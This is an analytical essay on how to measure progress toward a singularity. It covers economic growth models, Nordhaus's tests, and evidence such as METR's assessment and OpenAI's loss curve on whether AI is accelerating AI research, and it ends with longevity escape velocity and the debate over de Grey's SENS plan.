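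Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, criticized the data behind Kurzweil's broader claim of accelerating change. He was well placed to do so because he had compiled the lists of milestones that Kurzweil plotted, including some he had drawn up himself. He objected that the dates were rough and that the choice of milestones reflected what various authors considered important. The lists are also biased towards the present, because a historian can name a dozen important inventions from the twentieth century but nobody knows what was invented in a given century of the Stone Age.

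Modis also argued, in his 2012 essay *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, that natural growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. When a quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 1% below the matching exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below.

This is a good reason not to extend an exponential forever, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over as growth in the old one flattens, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis was also too quick to see a ceiling when he wrote that the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being. That number has more than doubled since.

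### Growth modes and a random hyperbola

Economic output followed an accelerating curve more closely than population did. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output rose roughly as 1/(T − t)² between AD 1 and 1973, because output per person grew along with population. This history can be interpreted in at least two ways.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modelled two million years of estimated economic output as a series of three exponential growth modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson said that the pattern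 "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century, or by about 2100.

Hanson is right to say "weakly", since he is extrapolating from two transitions. His figure for industry, a doubling every 6.3 years, is also less reliable than it looks, because it implies growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. In his model, actual growth is slower because the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry.

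David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single model to world output since 10,000 BC. In his 2020 paper, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push it up or down at every step, so the model produces a spread of possible futures instead of one curve. The median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources to the model, output could collapse as well as explode.

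Growth since about 1970 has been slower than Roodman's model predicts, just as population growth was after the 1970s. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slow and fast periods tend to persist, which the model leaves out. The commenter argues that including this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years, which would move the median to somewhere between 2067 and 2087.

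The same commenter suggests that population growth may have driven the whole acceleration. More people had more ideas, which raised output, which fed more people. The loop broke when richer families started having fewer children. If this is right, the old curve is no longer a guide to future growth unless something restores the loop. AI might restore it, because people can turn output into more machines much as they once turned food into more people, and machines may soon supply many of the ideas.

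### Two kinds of growth singularity

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of singularity in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II singularity, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

Type I can occur if machines take over all production. Output then depends only on the number and quality of the machines. If their quality improves by a steady percentage each year, each generation of machines helps build the next one faster, and the growth rate keeps rising. For example, it might go from 3% to 6% to 12% in successive decades.

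A Type II singularity can occur if machines also take over research, because more machines then produce more ideas, which in turn help produce more machines. The doomsday equation has the same kind of feedback, which leads to a singularity at a specific date unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough to offset it.

No real economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II model must fail before the date it gives for infinite output. An observer would also find it hard to tell the two types apart as they happened, because a growth rate that has risen from 3% to 12% is compatible with either. Both would transform daily life long before anyone could tell which was occurring.

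Both types depend on automating every essential task. If architects' drawings make up 5% of the cost of a house and AI makes them free, the price of the house falls by 5%, and further improvements in AI's drawings don't lower it any more. Aghion, Jones and Jones stress that growth may depend less on what we do well than on tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, devised a set of measurements to test this. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) concludes in its abstract that "the Singularity is not near". The results below come from his January 2017 revision, and the journal version appeared in 2021.

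Nordhaus estimates that the price of computing fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This alone need not speed up economic growth, because people also need other goods, such as food. The effect depends on how easily producers can use computing in place of other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 1.25 and the price of computing halves relative to wages, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so they spend about 19% more on it relative to wages. If the price keeps falling, nearly all spending eventually goes to the input that is improving fastest. With an elasticity below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks towards zero, however good computers become.

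Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years, which is a Type I singularity. Wages also soar, rising by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero. This differs from Hanson's forecast of subsistence wages because Nordhaus's workers do not have to compete with cheap copies of themselves.

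For practical purposes, Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a rate at which output doubles in under four years. Most writers give no such threshold. A judge would still need to specify how long the growth must last, because American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020 as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which would make total consumption grow faster. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found that spending tended to shift slightly away from those goods, slowing growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He notes that consumers could not cause a true singularity in any case, because growth could never exceed the rate in the fastest-improving industry.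 His other tests concern production.

| What he measured | Why a singularity implies a change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | It must be above 1 for machines to replace workers without limit | About 1, too uncertain to decide |
| Productivity growth | Better machines raise output ever faster | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Income goes increasingly to the owners of machines | Rising; would reach 80% around 2100 |
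| Capital relative to output | The effective stock of machines outgrows what they produce | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Computers and software displace other equipment | Rising; more than a century to go |
| Productivity in other industries | Unrecorded improvements in computing would show up where firms use it | No broad acceleration |

In the last test, Nordhaus looked for technological progress that official figures miss. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that they miss much of the progress coming out of Silicon Valley, and Nordhaus agreed that they miss some of it. If a bank's computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the bank would seem to be producing more from the same inputs, and its measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

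*Are we approaching the singularity?* describes a further test, on wages. They should accelerate, as in the simulation, but their growth has been slowing.

The two positive results don't reliably show that a singularity is far off, because Nordhaus gets his distant dates by extending past trends. For capital's share of income, he assumes a steady rise of 0.47 percentage points a year until it reaches 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation. But in a singularity, such trends would speed up. If the yearly rise started at half a point and doubled every ten years, the share would rise by 35 points in three decades. The tests are good evidence that no singularity had begun by about 2014, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin.

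### The American economy in 2026

Updating two of the tests gives a mixed picture. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* compares the third quarter of 2026 with a year earlier, and the December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the figure to 2.4%. The average since 1947 is 2.2%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, clearly better than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but an economist shown only these numbers would not guess that anything unusual was going on. (They measure output per hour, whereas Nordhaus's 1% also allows for the capital that workers use, so the two are not directly comparable.)

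The quarterly figures are more dramatic and less reliable. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for the third quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later the Bureau had raised it to 4.9%. One good quarter shows very little, because a revision can exceed half the long-run average.

Workers' share of income has moved more clearly in the direction a singularity implies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in nonfarm businesses received 52.7% of output as compensation in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

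That leaves 47.3% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so the date is still in the 2090s. A falling labour share may also have nothing to do with AI. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of the earlier rise in capital's share to housing or faulty measurement. Companies that face less competition can also keep more of what they earn.

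### Would the data come too late?

National statistics could look normal until a singularity was nearly under way. Take an economy of 100 units in which AI accounts for 1 unit and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth over the next six years is:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3.0% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 14.7% | 24.2% |

In the first two years, nobody could distinguish this growth from an ordinary boom. Statisticians would probably publish the first convincing figures in the fourth year. Growth would be past Nordhaus's threshold by the sixth, leaving little time to act on those figures.

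Businesses also take years to learn how to use a new technology, as they did with steam and electricity, so AI could be far more capable than output figures would indicate. Weak productivity growth is therefore not evidence about what AI can do. But if offices and factories take a decade to reorganise around AI, the economic singularity is further away, and even a brilliant machine in a laboratory is not evidence that 20% growth is imminent.

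One remedy is to track the parts instead of the total. In the table above, AI's growth rate is 100% from the start. The doomsday equation's failure also showed in the population growth rate two decades before it showed in total population. Nordhaus partly tried to track the parts by measuring shares such as capital's, which should rise before growth takes off. But his data were yearly national averages, with no separate figures for AI. The speed of research inside AI companies might give an even earlier signal.

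John Quiggin, an Australian economist, suggests watching a different number, the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. He made this argument in a 2005 post, *Singularity draft review*. In October 2026 he reposted his review of Kurzweil's book as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), remarking that it "previewed nearly all of the claims we've been reading lately". The new post's subtitle puts superhuman AI twenty years away, like fusion power, but the argument in the review does not produce a date.

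If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same as before. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. After ten halvings, which cut the price to about a thousandth, they spend 32 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same ten halvings leave them spending 1/32 as much, and computing becomes almost free but economically unimportant, while the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because the familiar growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1.

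The argument has the same structure as Nordhaus's, and it explains the assumption behind the table of AI growth. If AI output doubles but its price halves, AI's share of the economy does not rise, and the explosion in the sixth year does not happen.

On 29 November Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applied this to the AI boom. He writes that if superintelligent agents become real, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, he expects it to transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others unchanged, and most of the money companies have put into giant data centres will be lost. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the moment, and links to a chart by Paul Kedrosky showing that spending on AI tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, has flattened out.

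Flat spending is weaker evidence than he suggests. If total spending stays level while prices fall, the elasticity is about 1, which is the knife-edge case. A few flat months could also mean that customers have used up their budgets for the year or are waiting for the next model. But companies already record prices and spending every month, so testing the second of Quiggin's scenarios doesn't require waiting for the national accounts. If spending on AI falls for several years while its price keeps dropping, that scenario will look right.

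## Can an intelligence explosion be measured as it begins?

An intelligence explosion would start inside AI companies, well before it appeared in national accounts. Some feedback already exists, because AI systems write code and propose experiments for the people who build their successors. Nobody has established whether this feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up AI research without continually adding people and chips.

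Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call that stronger condition "self-sustaining acceleration" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help (METR, 2026).

### Faster researchers, harder problems

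Each improvement in AI makes AI better at research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its software's efficiency makes it *s* times as fast at research but makes the next doubling take *d* times as much work. The next doubling then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last.

If a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips after each doubling, *s* is roughly 2. Starting with a doubling that takes 12 months, the process speeds up if *d* is 1.5 and fades if *d* is 3:

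| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed if *d* = 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Months needed if *d* = 3 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so the formula must fail before then, like the doomsday equation. In the second, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the condition another way in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They ask how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If the answer is above 1, *d* is below 2, and fully automated research would speed up. They conclude from past progress in software that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that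 the historical estimates imply research speeds up only with an extra feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He argues that ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, and physical limits eventually stop it. He cites the finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

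That example is less discouraging than it sounds. Density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. In the formula, *d* would be only 1.15. Thorstad's better objection is that huge increases in computing power have often produced modest gains in performance, for example in chess. If each doubling made AI only 1.1 times as fast at research, the process would fade even with returns as good as those in chips.

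### When thinking is not the bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of thinking and ten weeks of running experiments. Machines that think a hundred times as fast would cut the total from 20 weeks to 10.1, and thinking even faster would hardly shorten it further. But if the machines could also choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, a shortage of chips would slow them less.

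Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labs can replace computing with thinking. One of their two models implies that labs can do this readily, while the other, which allows for the growing size of leading AI models, implies that they cannot. Four companies over ten years are too little data to settle the question.

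Some improvements also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If a company stops adding compute, better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² even if the algorithms keep improving.

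A speed-up could also be real but temporary. If the code that runs a company's chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress would also stall if AI improved only some of the necessary steps in training. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are very likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model-building than others.

### Signs Vinge expected

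In 1993 Vinge listed symptoms that people should expect to see as a singularity approached, and one they should expect to see if it was not coming. Most are at least partly measurable.

| Sign | Can anyone measure it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Automation replaces higher- and higher-level jobs | Yes, from employers' records of who does which tasks | A job can change without disappearing |
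| Technology causes lasting unemployment | Yes, from official statistics | Recessions also put people out of work |
| Ideas spread faster, and radical ones soon seem commonplace | Partly, from how quickly people adopt them | Someone must decide which ideas are radical |
| Creative workers can no longer imagine a future ahead of technology | Only by asking them | Their answers may reflect fashion |
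| Counter-sign: hardware stops improving because nobody can automate its design | Yes, from chip performance | Different measures can disagree |

Vinge thought that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance might start to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but computing per dollar kept improving because manufacturers put more processors on each chip. Testing his prediction would therefore have required choosing the measure of performance in advance.

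Labour market signs, like output figures, would come late. Vinge expected the final step to surprise even the researchers involved. That is a good reason to measure AI research directly.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR staff spent eleven weeks on. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed staff surveys and internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

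METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

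Much of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers. This is an important limit because AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though they thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said, plausibly, that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

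dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, replotted the published points and found that a one-off jump followed by a smaller speed-up also fitted them quite well. The jump came with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than their predecessors, and growth afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. A company cannot repeat a jump in model size every few months, so it matters how much of the doubling came from this one.

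Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. (She was not involved in METR's assessment.) Suppose that better software and more computing each provided half of past progress. For the overall pace to double while computing grows as before, software must improve three times as fast. If software progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' work times the square root of computing for experiments, researchers must do nine times as much work.

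Cotra gives a range of four to nine times at the start of the speed-up. She thinks the figure today may be closer to ten, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Such reports are weak evidence on their own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

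Controlled trials would be better, but they are becoming hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more software developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse may be the ones AI helps most, so a trial of the rest probably underestimates the benefit. Timing each task is also unreliable when a developer has several AI agents working at once.

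Counting code avoids both problems but measures something else. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, says this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That assumption is doubtful because AI can easily write long-winded code.

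### The fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, the stage when a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of loss, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. It fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

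Loss on a fixed test can be compared across models from different years, and it has remained useful while many other tests have become too easy. But it doesn't measure anything models learn after pretraining, including through the reinforcement learning that teaches them to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss alone would therefore not have shown most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

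Mowshowitz also gives reasons for caution about the bend in the curve. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into units partway through, which can alter the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (2026), also on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out. If AI's help is the main cause, loss should keep falling fast through several more generations of models.

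Anthropic has since published its own curve. In the accompanying post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development, as OpenAI had proposed. According to Lorica, one worry is that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't capture.

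### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's errors about what counts as leading. Outside researchers could test this by rating a random sample of the same projects.

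Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude had completed its 26% instantly and people had done the other 74% at their old pace, the work would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. For AI to have doubled the pace of progress, Claude must also have greatly sped up the work that people led. The share could even rise with no gain in speed, if Claude took on projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

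Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". Even reaching it would not guarantee an explosion, because progress from fully automated research still fades if *d* is 3.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

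In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

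In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Basing a safety rule on an expectation makes sense, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But it makes the announcement much less useful as a measurement, because outsiders can't refute a statement about what a company expects. Anthropic could fix this by reporting what it has observed separately from what it expects, and by giving a date by which it expects to observe the doubling.

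Observation alone would not have settled the matter either, because a measure whose confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 can't be used to tell 1.97 from 2. The result also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found in April that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline period includes that change, so it mixes slower and faster progress. The recent speed-up would look smaller if compared with the faster part alone.

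### Sustained or fading?

Speed is a poor guide to whether AI progress sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like *r* in the chain-reaction version of the intelligence explosion. The number equals the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains sustain themselves only when it is above 1. In his basic model, a company that buys more chips or hires more people makes faster progress without changing this number.

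A process with a reproduction number above 1 may also start too slowly for anyone to notice. However much a company spends, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, a small gain grows by no more than 44% a year.

Studying one company may not be enough. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain a speed-up alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

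Cunningham and colleagues derived a rough numerical threshold from their version of the condition. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, so they took the return to research as 1. The Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. With these figures, a speed-up sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%.

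They then estimated how much productivity had actually risen per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, productivity would have risen only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate.

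Their paper came out before METR's assessment, so the calculation is worth repeating. The fourfold figure dates from April 2026, and staff reported about twelvefold in November. At the recent trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, its models would have gained about 17 points over those seven months. A threefold increase over 17 points is about 7% per point, still well short of 15%. The two reports may not be comparable, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's. Progress can also double while the feedback is below the threshold, because companies are adding chips and staff.

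Better evidence would come from the following measurements:

| Measurement | If the speed-up sustains itself | If it is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Time between equal gains, with staff and chips held constant | Gets shorter | Gets longer |
| Extra research effort per index point | Stays above about 15% | Stays below it, or falls back |
| Kinds of research that AI improves | Spread to new model designs and ways of learning | Stay within easily checked work, such as faster code |
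| Output of a team given more AI labour but no more chips | Keeps rising | Soon stops rising |

Companies are unlikely to hold their staff and chips fixed for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. An even cheaper method would be for managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

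Without such experiments, outsiders will have to judge from the pace of AI progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic's index is rising much faster than 29 points a year by late 2027, and growth in computing has not sped up, she will look more right than most forecasters. A return to the earlier rate of about 15 points a year would suggest that the recent acceleration was temporary. A steady 29 would be harder to interpret because, on Cotra's reasoning, AI's help must keep growing just to maintain that pace. The feedback loop could therefore be strengthening even if the index showed no further acceleration.

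## Evidence on lifespan and brain emulation

An intelligence explosion would transform machines first, but two other routes to posthumanity would change human beings directly, by letting them live indefinitely or by running their brains as software. Researchers already measure human lifespans and how well they can model small brains, so they could detect progress on either route long before anyone could confirm a life expectancy of 500 years.

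### Adding a year every year

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which remaining life expectancy at each age rises by at least a year per year. People who grew a year older could then expect to have at least as much time left as before. They could still die of accidents or disease, but their risk of dying would no longer rise as they aged.

Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, expressed this as a rate that statisticians could check. At the ages when most people die, each extra year of age raises the risk of death by about 10%. If death rates at every age also fell by 10% each year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant. For example, an 80-year-old with a 5% risk of dying within the year would have a 13% risk at 90 with no medical progress. The risk at 90 would be 10.6% if death rates fell by 2% a year, and 4.5% if they fell by 10% a year.

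The same arithmetic makes life expectancy hard to raise. Because the risk of death doubles with about every seven years of age, halving the death rate at every age adds only about seven years of life. To reach escape velocity, medicine would have to halve death rates again about every seven years.

A sensible test of predictions about longer lifespans would require life expectancy to rise by ten years over a decade, at several ages. A large rise in a single year would not be enough. American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022, but only because fewer people were dying of Covid-19, and remaining life expectancy at 65 rose by half a year.

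### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes does not seem to have happened. At a conference in 2024 he said that diligent people would reach longevity escape velocity by 2029, and his book of that year said "around 2030". In interviews this year he gave the date as 2032, according to *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026), so his predicted date has moved back about as fast as time has passed. De Grey now gives roughly even odds for the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

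In the book, Kurzweil limits the forecast to "the most diligent and informed people", so no one can refute it with national statistics. If a health enthusiast dies of old age in 2035, a defender of the forecast can say she was not diligent enough.

Researchers could fix this by enrolling the diligent people in advance. Suppose 10,000 of them are 70 years old and have a 2% risk of dying within the year. If that risk rises by the usual 10% a year, about 285 will die in the sixth year. If they have reached escape velocity, so that their risk stays at 2%, about 180 will. Chance would typically move either figure by fewer than 20, so the result would be clear. The study would have to test whether their risk rises, because people who look after themselves start with a lower risk anyway.

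Kurzweil expects AI to speed up medicine by replacing clinical trials with simulations that take hours. But researchers would have to check such a simulation against real people before trusting it, which could take years for a drug that delays death in old age.

### The slowing of the gains

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky is the best-known sceptic. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Italy and France). Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by about 6.5 years over the period, but the gains slowed. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow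 ageing itself.

They count a rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year as "radical", which is less than a third of what escape velocity requires. The rise they observed was 0.22 years per year, equivalent to death rates falling by about 2% annually. For Kurzweil to be right about the general population, death rates would have to be falling five times as fast by 2032.

Some replies dispute the trend. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, finds slower gains in Western Europe but continued improvement in leading regions in Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, many people also thought progress was nearly exhausted, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease extended lives again.

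Others accept the trend but doubt that it is relevant. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer lives, argues that past medicine treated the diseases of old age one by one, so its record is a poor guide to therapies aimed at ageing. An expert interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* likewise says that historical data show a "glass mortality floor" for present technology but not whether anyone can break it. Olshansky's conclusion already allows for this, and according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he wants more research into ageing to give people more healthy years. The study is good evidence that ordinary medical progress will not lead to escape velocity, but not evidence about treatments that did not exist in 2019.

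In TAME, a proposed American trial of the diabetes drug metformin, about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 would take the drug or a placebo for six years. Researchers would compare how soon each group developed heart disease, cancer, dementia and other conditions of old age. "Biological clocks", which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, can provide faster results, but a drug might change the marks without changing when people die.

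Even a drug that cut death rates at every age by a quarter would add only about three years of life. To sustain escape velocity, researchers would need to add another equally powerful treatment about every three years.

### A prize for proving a plan unworthy

De Grey thinks such a series of treatments is feasible. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), divides the damage of ageing into seven categories and proposes a therapy for each. He argues that if the first therapies gave people another 20 years, researchers would have that time to develop better ones.

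In 2005 the magazine Technology Review tried to settle whether SENS was science. Together with the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped create, it offered $20,000 to anyone who could show that the plan was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". According to Live Science, five teams entered and three met the terms.

The five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, announced in July 2006 that nobody had won. They preferred the entry by Preston Estep and colleagues, but Venter wrote that it had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion. He added that the plan's supporters had not made a compelling case either. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, still paid his half of the prize to Estep's team, according to Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*.

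Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained that none of the judges was an expert on ageing. He said an untested plan that mixed real science with speculation was extremely difficult to prove wrong, so his team had tried to show that SENS had the typical features of pseudoscience, such as misrepresenting evidence. In one easily checked example, de Grey had cited two graphs as evidence that a certain kind of error in gene regulation builds up more slowly in old mice. Estep replied that the graphs showed this only for mutant mice, and that in normal mice the errors increased at every age.

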